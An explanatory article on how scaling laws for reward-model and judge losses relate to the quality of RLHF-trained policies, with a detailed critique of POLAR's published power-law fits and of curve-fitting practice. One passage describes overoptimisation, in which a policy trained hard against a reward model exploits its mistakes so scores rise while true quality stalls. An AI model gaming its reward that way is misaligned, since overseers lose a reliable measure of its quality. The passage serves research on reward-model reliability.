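# What scaling laws for reward-model and judge losses predict about alignment quality

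## From a reward model's loss to a trained policy

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response written by a language model. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers, and reward models learn from these choices. To train a chat assistant, developers have it produce answers, score them with the reward model, and make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

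Reward models usually start as language models. Their training loss, which measures how badly they do their training task, often falls along a smooth curve as the model or its dataset grows. Developers have fitted such curves to small reward models and cited the fit as evidence that bigger ones will align language models better. Whether that follows depends on several steps between the curve and the finished assistant, and on what a study means by "better aligned". In practice, studies use a benchmark score, a win rate against another model, or the verdict of a stronger model.

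### Scores, verdicts and preference pairs

To make a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for the whole response. A judge, or generative reward model, still generates text. It reads a prompt with two responses and writes which is better. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common kind is "LLM-as-a-judge", a language model used as an evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) distinguishes answer-only judges, which output A or B straight away, from thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first. The language model that learns from the scores or verdicts is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which in this case are words.

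Reward models and trained judges learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text task they liked, and at each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

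### The loss on one pair

Training needs a number for how far the scores are from the labels. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If the response that the label prefers has score $s_w$ and the other has score $s_l$, the reward model's implied probability for the labelled choice is

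$$\sigma(s_w - s_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}}$$

and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose a reward model scores one response 2.4 and another 1.4. The gap is 1, so the model gives the higher-scored response a probability of σ(1), about 0.731, of being preferred. If the label agrees, the loss is −ln 0.731, about 0.31. If it disagrees, the loss is −ln 0.269, about 1.31. When the scores are equal, the loss is ln 2, about 0.693, whichever response the label favours, so this is also the loss of a reward model that has learned nothing. Widening the gap adds more to the loss for a wrong ranking than it removes from the loss for a right one. With a gap of 3, a right ranking has a loss of 0.05 and a wrong one 3.05, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct rankings in the average.

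Answer-only judges use a closely related loss. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the correct label, so an even split between A and B again gives a loss of 0.693. Raychev and colleagues instead train thinking judges with a reward for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, so accuracy can be plotted against size, but there is no loss of the same kind.

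Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) that a reward model or judge ranks as the labels do. It depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much. It also depends on which pairs are tested. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on replies from three successive kinds of assistant, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 70% to 67% as the replies got better and the differences harder to see.

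A reward model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. If two responses' scores differ by 1, for example, a calibrated model ranks them correctly about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and that those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

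### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy's parameters. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the response with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes similar answers more or less likely depending on the score. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the update depends on how many standard deviations each score is above or below the group's average. A judge doesn't produce scores, so developers have to construct them. The usual way, as Wang and colleagues describe it, is to compare each new answer with a reference answer and use the probability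 that the judge prefers the new one as its reward. Raychev and colleagues instead use the judge's verdicts directly. In their method, online DPO (direct preference optimisation), the policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and the update raises the probability of that answer relative to the other.

Either route moves the responses away from what the original policy would have written. KL divergence measures this shift as the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the new policy than under the original. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln N − (N−1)/N, which gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract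 a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to the original. Bai and colleagues set the multiplier at 0.001 and suspected that this penalty was unnecessary.

The policy is kept close to its starting point because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained hard against it learns to exploit its mistakes. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the reward model's score keeps rising but true quality stalls or falls. Bai and colleagues looked for it by splitting their preference pairs in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave the higher score. This test can miss some overoptimisation because the two reward models could share the same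 errors.

Measuring true quality means paying people to compare a great many responses, so experimenters often use a gold evaluator instead, a stronger reference model that stands in for true human preference. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then used the gold model to score responses optimised against the smaller ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. This design makes measurement cheaper and repeatable, but the judgments come from a model rather than from people. The gold evaluator of Raychev and colleagues learned from Reddit votes on stories, and they warn that agreement with those votes does not show that it can reliably judge the stories that policies write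 later.

### The curve

A scaling law relates loss to scale, which may mean the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The usual form is a power law with a floor, which Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, write for model size N as

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha}$$

E is the irreducible loss, the floor that the loss approaches as the model grows. A sets the height of the curve above that floor, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that a tenfold increase in scale multiplies the part above the floor by $10^{-\alpha}$. That part halves when α is 0.3, but 89% of it remains with a shallow exponent of 0.05. The loss minus its floor is a straight line on a log-log plot.

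*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) treats irreducible loss, the floor that no model can get below, as an estimate of the entropy of the data. In preference data, much of that entropy comes from people disagreeing. If people split 73 to 27 on every pair, the best possible reward model would predict exactly that split and still have a loss of 0.58, not far below the 0.693 from guessing 50/50.

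Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they estimate it together with the exponent when they fit the curve. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor out can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. Zhao and Ren describe the power law as the middle of the curve, between the floor and an upper plateau where the model does no better than its best guess. Gao and colleagues' reward models, whatever their size, stayed near that plateau until they had about 2,000 comparisons to learn from.

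### Auxiliary losses and the forum votes of 2021

People's choices between assistants' answers are expensive to collect, so developers often train a reward model first on a larger, cheaper set of comparisons. The loss on that first task is an auxiliary loss, meaning that the task stands in for the one that matters. The first task can be quite remote from human preference. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the POLAR reward models first learn to tell whether two responses come from the same policy, and only then learn from human rankings. Even the Bradley-Terry loss on human labels is a stand-in when what matters is the trained policy, though it is a closer one.

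Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced preference model pretraining, a stage between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning on human labels. They paired answers to the same question on the question-and-answer site StackExchange and labelled the one with more upvotes as better, counting the questioner's acceptance of an answer as a bonus. They took more pairs from Reddit comments and from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, labelling the restored Wikipedia text as better. This gave them over 8 million training pairs without collecting new human labels.

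The extra pretraining stage was meant to reduce the number of human labels needed afterwards. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, it clearly raised average accuracy on summarisation, commonsense and ethics tests for models above about a billion parameters, but did little for smaller ones. The gain was smaller with 5,000 pairs. Pretraining on the preference loss alone transferred poorly and was typically worse than skipping the stage. The stage helped once the team added the ordinary next-word loss on the better text of each pair, so the preference loss does not fully explain the benefit.

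Scaling was a side matter in the 2021 work by Askell and colleagues. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which later studied it at length, describes it as unexplored there. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix to the 2021 work plots the pretraining loss against model size for each source. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, fell off the trend. Askell and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that the cause might be too little data, a floor set by the entropy of the data, or poor training settings. The same model still transferred to new tasks significantly better than the smaller ones. A single outlier is thin evidence, but here a model's place on the loss curve was a poor guide to its usefulness.

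### The chain of inference

In the same paper, Askell and colleagues gave an early statement of the expectation behind today's scaling claims, that the results of reinforcement learning would improve "roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities". They reasoned that a model that has trouble recognising a good outcome will also have trouble learning to produce one, and they thought this logic "should become irrefutable" once the preference model supplies the reward.

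Predicting a policy's quality from reward-model losses takes four steps, each of which raises a separate question. The steps are fitting a curve to the losses of small reward models, using the curve to predict the loss at larger scale, estimating preference accuracy from the predicted loss, and estimating the policy's quality from that accuracy.

1. **Small-model losses to fitted curve.** Do the measured points pin down a floor and an exponent, or would quite different curves pass through them about as well?
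2. **Fitted curve to predicted loss.** Does the curve continue beyond the models that produced it? Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further out the forecast goes, and that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve itself.
3. **Predicted loss to preference accuracy.** How many more pairs does a given drop in loss put in the right order? And whose preferences do those pairs record: those of the people the assistant will serve, or those of forum voters?
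4. **Preference accuracy to policy quality.** Does a reward model that ranks a fixed set of pairs better also train a better policy, when the policy is free to write responses unlike any in that set, and how does the answer change as the training pushes harder?

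## Working out what a published exponent promises

POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning, is a family of reward models that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released in 2025. It suits a worked example because Dou and colleagues published both power laws fitted to the losses of small reward models and benchmark scores for policies trained with larger ones. The loss in those power laws comes from a task that involves no human preferences.

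### The task behind the loss

Each training example starts with the opening of an ordinary text, up to 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The team draws two language models at random from a pool of 184. The first model continues the text twice and the second continues it once. One of the first model's continuations, $A_1$, serves as a reference. The reward model reads the opening $p$, the reference and one other continuation, and outputs a score. It should score the first model's other continuation, $A_2$, above the second model's continuation, $B$. The loss is

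$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with "written by the same model" in place of "preferred by a person", so guessing still gives 0.693.

The right choice depends on which model wrote the reference, not on the quality of the text. The pool includes Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. If the small model wrote the reference, its other continuation is the right choice, even if the large model's is far better. The choice flips if the large model wrote the reference. Dou and colleagues call the task "criterion-agnostic" and count this as a strength because it needs no human labels, which let them generate 3.6 trillion tokens of training data.

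Their reason for expecting such a task to help comes from the mathematics of the KL penalty. Suppose developers maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. The best possible policy, π*, then takes the original policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

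$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor, the same for every response y to the prompt x. So a reward amounts to a measure of how much likelier a response is under the target policy than under the original one, and a model that can tell policies apart has learned something close to that. The equation motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works. It assumes that the probabilities under both policies are known, whereas POLAR has to guess from one sample of the target's writing.

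The second stage, fine-tuning, adds human judgment. Annotators rank three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pretraining took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, while fine-tuning took only 16 GPUs for half an hour.

The finished reward model still needs a reference answer for every prompt. During reinforcement learning, strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 supply these answers, and the policy gets a higher reward for answers that the reward model scores as closer to them. In one published example, the prompt is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer is one sentence. A correct answer in slightly different words scores −1.3, a correct answer that first spells out the word scores −6.5, and a wrong answer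 that reuses the reference's wording scores −9.5. The ranking is right, but the two correct answers are 5.2 apart, while the second correct answer is only 3.0 above the wrong one.

In one test of agreement with human preference, the first stage of training, which the power laws describe, left the reward model about as accurate as a generic similarity score. Dou and colleagues tested a 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model before any fine-tuning. On questions where the model saw the top-ranked answer and had to pick the better of two others, it agreed with the rankings 66.3% of the time. Choosing the answer whose text was more similar to the top-ranked answer, as measured by an off-the-shelf OpenAI embedding model, gave 65.5%. Fine-tuning raised POLAR's figure to 74.0%.

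### The fits in plain numbers

For the scaling experiment, the team trained five reward models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. They measured the loss on held-out examples of the same-model task and fitted two power laws, one for the number of parameters N and one for training compute C:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425} \qquad\qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

The R² values are 0.9886 and 0.9912. R² is the share of the variation in the loss that the fitted line accounts for, so values this close to 1 mean the points lie near the line. R² doesn't measure how steep the line is, so a line with a tenth of the slope could have the same R².

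The plot of the first fit labels its horizontal axis in billions of parameters, but the formula only produces losses in the plotted range, about 0.36 to 0.42, if N counts single parameters. If N were in billions, the formula would give a 1-billion-parameter model a loss of 0.9, which is worse than guessing.

The exponent alone determines the percentage reduction in loss from a proportional increase in scale. Multiplying the scale by $k$ multiplies the loss by $k^{-\alpha}$, so halving the loss requires multiplying the scale by $2^{1/\alpha}$.

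| Change | Model size (α = 0.0425) | Training compute (α = 0.0342) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the scale | loss falls 2.9% | loss falls 2.3% |
| 10 times the scale | loss falls 9.3% | loss falls 7.6% |
| 100 times the scale | loss falls 17.8% | loss falls 14.6% |
| Scale needed to halve the loss | about 12 million times | about 630 million times |

The size formula gives a loss of about 0.424 at 50 million parameters and 0.373 at 1 billion, a drop of 12% over the experiment's twentyfold range. Extended to the two sizes that the team released, it gives 0.364 at 1.8 billion and 0.343 at 7 billion, a drop of 5.6% between them. Each loss corresponds to a typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the reward model assigns to the right choice, which is different from the model's accuracy. That probability is 65% for the smallest fitted model, 69% for the largest, and 71% at 7 billion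 parameters if the curve holds.

The third decimal place in those losses is unreliable because the published constant, 0.9, is given to only one digit. Its true value could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, so every loss could be off by about 5% in the same direction. The percentages in the table are unaffected because the constant cancels out.

The two formulas also give inconsistent losses. The compute plot runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹, and at the upper end the compute formula gives a loss of about 0.46. But the size formula gives 0.42 for the smallest of the five models and 0.37 for the largest. For the compute formula to give 0.37, C would have to be roughly 400 times the largest value on the plot. Rounding can't explain this gap. Perhaps the two fits use different held-out data, or losses from different points in training, but Dou and colleagues don't discuss it. Both exponents may be sound,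 but a reader who wanted to forecast an actual loss, rather than just a percentage change, would have to find out which curve applies.

### Why a small exponent need not mean a small benefit

The exponent alone doesn't show whether a 9% fall in loss is too small to justify a model ten times larger.

The fits leave out the irreducible loss, which this task almost certainly has. Of the 131 base models in POLAR's pool (those without chat training), 78 are checkpoints of a single model, saved at different points in its training. If POLAR draws models evenly, about a third of the pairs of base models consist of two such checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints must often produce text that nobody could tell apart, so some loss will always remain on those pairs.

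Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 0.30. The part of the loss above the floor would then fall from 0.124 at 50 million parameters to 0.073 at 1 billion. That is a drop of 41%, compared with 12% for the total loss, so the same five reward models would seem to improve much faster with size. But larger models could lower the loss by at most another 0.073, so no increase in size would ever halve it.

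The loss is also an average, so a fall in it doesn't show which pairs changed. The predicted fall between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters is about 0.02. If the loss stayed the same on nine pairs in ten, it would have to fall by an average of 0.2 on the rest, which is a lot. Those pairs might be the subtle comparisons that matter most when a policy is already good, but they might equally be pairs that a larger model separates by a quirk of formatting, in which case the policy would gain little.

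The only way to find out how much a policy gains from a given fall in this loss is to train policies and measure them. In POLAR's experiments, the reward model scores answers to 1.25 million prompts during training, so a slight but consistent improvement in the scores could add up. But the policy might already be learning all it can from the smaller reward model.

### What happened when the released models trained policies

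The team used the 1.8-billion- and 7-billion-parameter reward models to train four existing chat models, then averaged the trained models' scores on 20 benchmarks covering chat, instruction following, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. "Alignment quality" here therefore includes a good deal of general ability.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with POLAR 1.8B | Trained with POLAR 7B | Difference between the two |
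|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 52.71 | 56.33 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 60.35 | 60.90 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 68.55 | 70.47 | 1.92 |

Both reward models clearly helped, and the larger one helped more every time. The two had looked much closer on the preference tests, where the 7B model agreed with the human rankings 76.3% of the time and the 1.8B model 74.0%. Dou and colleagues describe this as similar performance and conclude that standard preference tests may not measure everything that makes a reward model useful.

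The extra benefit from the larger reward model varied more than sixfold between policies, though the predicted fall in loss was the same for all four. For Llama, about 60% of the extra benefit came from three of the 20 benchmarks (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench), in which a language model grades open-ended answers. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 50 with the smaller reward model to 72 with the larger. For InternLM3, the same three benchmarks contributed nothing to the small gain. The published figures are averages over several training runs with no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether differences of 0.55 and 0.58 are more than noise.

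To check whether the policies could have improved just by seeing good reference answers, the team trained three of the four to imitate the same references directly, with no reward model. Two ended up slightly below where they started, and the third, Qwen2.5-32B, gained 1.3 points, compared with 6.0 from reinforcement learning with POLAR 7B. So the reward model added something that the references alone did not.

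The most informative experiment removes parts of the method. Starting from the same InternLM2.5 language models, the team trained reward models without the pretraining stage, and then without pretraining or reference answers. They used each reward model to train InternLM3-8B.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy average, 1.8B | Policy average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
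| Full POLAR | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| No pretraining stage | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| No pretraining stage, no references | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.60 | 59.73 |

Skipping pretraining barely changed preference accuracy, which even rose by 0.2 points at 7B, but it lowered the trained policy's score by 3.15 points at 1.8B and 2.42 at 7B. The 1.8B reward model with pretraining also produced a better policy than the 7B one without it, despite being less accurate on the preference tests. This is good evidence that pretraining on the same-model task helps, at least for this policy.

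The table is much weaker evidence that *more* of that pretraining, or a lower loss on it, would help further. Going from 1.8B to 7B added 0.58 points with the full method, 1.31 without pretraining, and 2.13 without pretraining or references. Size therefore mattered least when pretraining was present, and we would expect the opposite if the larger reward model were better because of its lower pretraining loss. Three small differences on one policy can't establish a trend, and the full method may be closer to the best that InternLM3 can do. But the larger model was also better without any POLAR pretraining, so the fitted curve can't account for all of POLAR 7B's advantage over POLAR 1.8B.

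### Between the curve and the policies

The team reports no policies trained with any of the five reward models used to fit the power laws. The two released reward models, which the team did use to train policies, are 1.8 and 7 times the size of the largest fitted one. Their POLAR pretraining used 0.94 trillion tokens for the smaller and 3.6 trillion for the larger, compared with at most 54 billion in the scaling experiment.

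This makes it hard to treat even the two released models as a test of size. The larger one had about four times the parameters and about four times the pretraining data, so it used roughly 15 times the compute. The size formula predicts that its loss would be 5.6% lower, while the compute formula predicts 8.8%. The language models they started from had also been trained on different amounts of ordinary text, which the team puts at 2.5 trillion tokens for the 1.8B model and 4 trillion for the 7B model.

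Dou and colleagues don't say how they initialized the five fitted models. In a separate search for good learning rates, they used small base models already trained on 130 to 220 billion tokens, so the five may well have started the same way. If they did, the released models had a large head start that the formulas leave out. If the five started from random parameters instead, the curve describes a different kind of training from the one that produced the released models. Either way, 0.364 and 0.343 are the formula's predictions at those sizes, and the real losses could be lower.

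The paper plots the pretraining losses of both released models, which fall steadily, but doesn't compare their final values with the fitted curve. That comparison would have been a useful check on the extrapolation, and it may still be possible. InternLM's *POLAR* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers both sizes in a base version as well as the finished one, so outsiders with suitable held-out examples could measure the base models' losses.

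The published claims go further than these measurements. In the abstract of the paper's NeurIPS conference version, Dou and colleagues report "a clear power-law relationship between computation and performance", where performance is the loss on the same-model task. The conference slides, *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), present the two fits and cite them as a sign of POLAR's potential to produce stronger and more general reward models. No experiment in the paper relates a policy's score to its reward model's loss, though the policy results are encouraging and the claim may turn out to be right. Testing it would require fine-tuning reward models with several different pretraining losses on the same human rankings, then training the same policy with each. The five small models already cover a range of losses from about 0.42 to 0.37, and fine-tuning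 them would take little compute. The reinforcement learning would take much more, since each run with a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters took 32 GPUs about two days.

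## Testing a curve fitted to a few models

The forecasts for larger POLAR models come from extending a straight line through the losses of five small ones. The line passes close to all five points, but other curves do too, and they give different losses at larger sizes. Developers can rule out some of these curves before they pay for a large reward model.

### Different curves through the same losses

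POLAR's size formula, which has no irreducible loss, gives 0.424 at 50 million parameters and 0.373 at 1 billion. For a curve with a floor of 0.30 to pass through the same two losses, the part above the floor has to shrink by a factor of about 1.694 while the model grows by a factor of 20. The exponent is then ln 1.694 / ln 20, or 0.176, and the curve is

$$L = 0.30 + 2.8\,N^{-0.176}$$

The same calculation works for any other floor below the measured losses. With a floor of 0.20, for example, the exponent is 0.086.

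| Floor | Exponent | 50M | 200M | 1B | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0425 | 0.424 | 0.399 | 0.373 | 0.343 | 0.311 |
| 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.424 | 0.399 | 0.373 | 0.346 | 0.320 |
| 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.424 | 0.397 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.335 |

At 200 million parameters, the pure power law and the curve with a floor of 0.30 differ by about 0.0025, close to the widest gap in the measured range. The gap is more than three times as wide at 7 billion parameters and about nine times as wide at 70 billion. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the loss by 9.3% on the pure power law but by 4.9% on the curve with the floor. At about 170 billion parameters, the pure power law drops below 0.30, a loss that no model could reach if the floor were real.

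A high R² does not show that a curve is the right one. When losses fall steadily, nearly all of their variation comes from that fall, so any curve that falls at about the right rate will have a high R². Suppose the five models had 50, 100, 200 and 500 million and 1 billion parameters, and their losses lay exactly on the curve with the floor of 0.30. A straight line through the logarithms of those losses would have an R² of 0.997, which is higher than POLAR's 0.9886, even though the straight line is the wrong formula.

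At those same sizes, an R² of 0.9886 means the losses differ from the line by about 0.002 on average, so the scatter is about as large as the difference between the two curves. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for a trend in the residuals, which can reveal a changing slope or a floor. Here, the smallest and largest models would lie above the line and the middle ones below it, by about 0.3% of the loss. That trend is too small to detect in five points with a typical scatter of 0.5%.

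Taking more points from the same training runs doesn't solve the problem. A developer who saves each of five models 20 times during training can plot 100 losses, but they come from only five runs. The losses in one run share the same starting parameters, data order and learning rate, which controls the size of each update. If the learning rate was a poor choice, all 20 points from that run will be too high. Error bars that treat the 100 points as independent measurements will be much too narrow.

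*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, tried adding mid-training losses to fits for two collections of language models. This sometimes made the fitted curve more stable, but the effect was unreliable and depended on other choices in the fit.

### How much tuning small models need

A scaling law describes the best loss a model of each size can reach. Developers observe that loss only if they choose good hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per update. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than its size requires, and the excess distorts the fitted curve.

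Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much this matters. They trained ordinary language models of seven sizes, each roughly double the last, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They fitted the curve to the four smallest sizes, from 4 to 34 million, and used the 67- and 134-million-parameter models to guide decisions during the research. The 268-million-parameter models were for the final test. The formula was

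$$L(p, d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens and ε is the irreducible loss. The fit has to estimate all five constants.

At each size, the team trained models with randomly chosen values for seven hyperparameters, trying more than 800 settings at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. To see what a less thorough search would have found, the team refitted the law with fewer settings per size and tested each fit against the best losses from the full search.

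| Settings tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

The number of settings mattered more than any other choice in the fitting procedure. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Choosing the best settings separately for each amount of training data halved the squared error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut it by 98%. The team could recognise a law without these refinements, but not with too few settings.

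The results are good news for anyone who wants to experiment with little compute. Models this small do follow scaling laws when thoroughly tuned, though many researchers had concluded that they don't. The law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters predicted the losses of the 268-million-parameter models to within about 0.0045 bits per character (the team's unit of loss). The larger models were eight times the size of the largest in the fit and, because training data grew in proportion, used about 64 times the compute.

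Small models need such a long search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries the same few settings at every size, the smallest models will therefore tend to end up furthest from their best loss. This makes the curve too steep and the forecast for large models too optimistic.

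How much an error matters depends on where it occurs. Lourie and colleagues work this out for a straight line through the logarithms of the losses. Let $u_j$ be the logarithm of size j, $\bar u$ the average over the K sizes in the fit, and $u_\star$ the logarithm of the size to forecast. An error in the log loss at size j then changes the forecast by that error times

$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_\star - \bar u)(u_j - \bar u)}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)^2}$$

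Suppose a curve is fitted to four sizes, each double the last, and used to forecast three doublings beyond the largest, like the step from 34 to 268 million parameters. The multipliers, from the smallest size to the largest, are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. A loss that is 1% too high makes the forecast about 1.1% too low if it occurs at the smallest size, and 1.6% too high if it occurs at the largest. An equal percentage error at all four sizes would shift the forecast by that same percentage, so the larger distortions come from tuning some sizes better than others.

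These experiments trained language models from scratch. Reward models usually don't start from scratch, so their developers may need to try fewer settings. But a paper that fits a law to a few reward models should still report how many settings the developers tried at each size.

### Why good tuning leaves the tail uncertain

Lourie and colleagues also tested longer extrapolations by drawing independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes and fitting a separate law to each sample. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly between samples.

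As the model and its dataset grow, the terms in the formula that depend on size shrink towards zero, so the forecast eventually depends almost entirely on the estimated floor. But the small models' losses are still far above the floor and contain little information about where it is. Lourie and colleagues conclude that the estimate isn't reliable until the losses begin to level off. Leaving the floor out of the formula doesn't solve the problem, because that assumes a floor of zero.

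The uncertainty can even reverse a comparison between two methods. The team compared two placements of a language model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. Pre-norm places these layers before each main block of computation, and post-norm places them after. Pre-norm had the lower loss over the sizes they trained. When they fitted each design with its own floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they made the two designs share a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The team favoured pre-norm, partly because it was ahead near the data, where the laws are most reliable, and partly because post-norm was harder to tune. A claim that one kind of reward model scales better than another has the same problem if the two curves cross only beyond the largest model tested.

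### Choices that change the fitted curve

Even with a fixed set of measured losses, researchers have to make choices that affect the curve. Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to three collections of language models, changing one choice at a time, and looked mainly at the balance between model size and training data that each law implied was best. This balance shifted considerably when they left out models above about 100 million parameters, and also when they changed the starting values for the algorithm that searches for the best-fitting constants. The algorithm can settle on different constants for the same formula and data depending on where it starts, and searching from 4,500 starting points did not reliably bring the law closer to earlier published ones.

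Li and colleagues' advice on tuning seems to conflict with that of Lourie and colleagues. Li and colleagues found that searching for the best learning rate at each size gave a less stable fit than using one fixed rate, and they recommend fixing the rate or setting it by a formula. They suspect that the true best rate fell between the values they tried, so each size missed its best loss by a different amount. If so, the two findings are compatible, because a coarse search adds uneven errors that a much longer search removes. A fixed rate may give a smoother curve but not a more accurate one. In one comparison, the curve fit the measured losses most closely when every size used the rate that suited the 1-billion-parameter models, although that rate was wrong for the smaller models.

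The survey suggests that most scaling-law papers give readers little information for judging the laws. Of the 51 papers, 45 fitted a quantitative law, but only 28 described how they fitted it and 19 provided analysis code. Among those that stated how many data points they used, the number ranged from four to several hundred. Most papers didn't report any meaningful validation of their laws, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a law can be extended.

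### A law checked at 10 and 100 times the compute

Google DeepMind published a more careful check, on reinforcement learning rather than reward models, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The reward came from the game itself, so the agents had no imperfect reward model to exploit.

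The team rated the agents with Elo scores, the system used in chess. They ran every agent on the same set of game instances, counted the agent with the higher score on each instance as the winner, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. In the fitted law, Elo rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. They fitted the law to agents trained with between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations.

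| Game | Compute, relative to the largest fitted budget | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 10 times the compute, the forecast was about 40 rating points too high for one game and about 40 too low for the other. At 100 times, the forecasts were still useful, but both were about 80 points too high, roughly double the earlier error. An agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time.

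The two distances also provide different kinds of evidence. At 10 times the compute, the team trained agents of several sizes and compared the forecast with the best result. At 100 times, they had enough compute for only the size their laws recommended, with ten repeats per game. A shortfall at 100 times could mean that the performance forecast was wrong or that another size would have done better. Zheng and colleagues present the larger run as a demonstration of the laws in use, not as a test of them.

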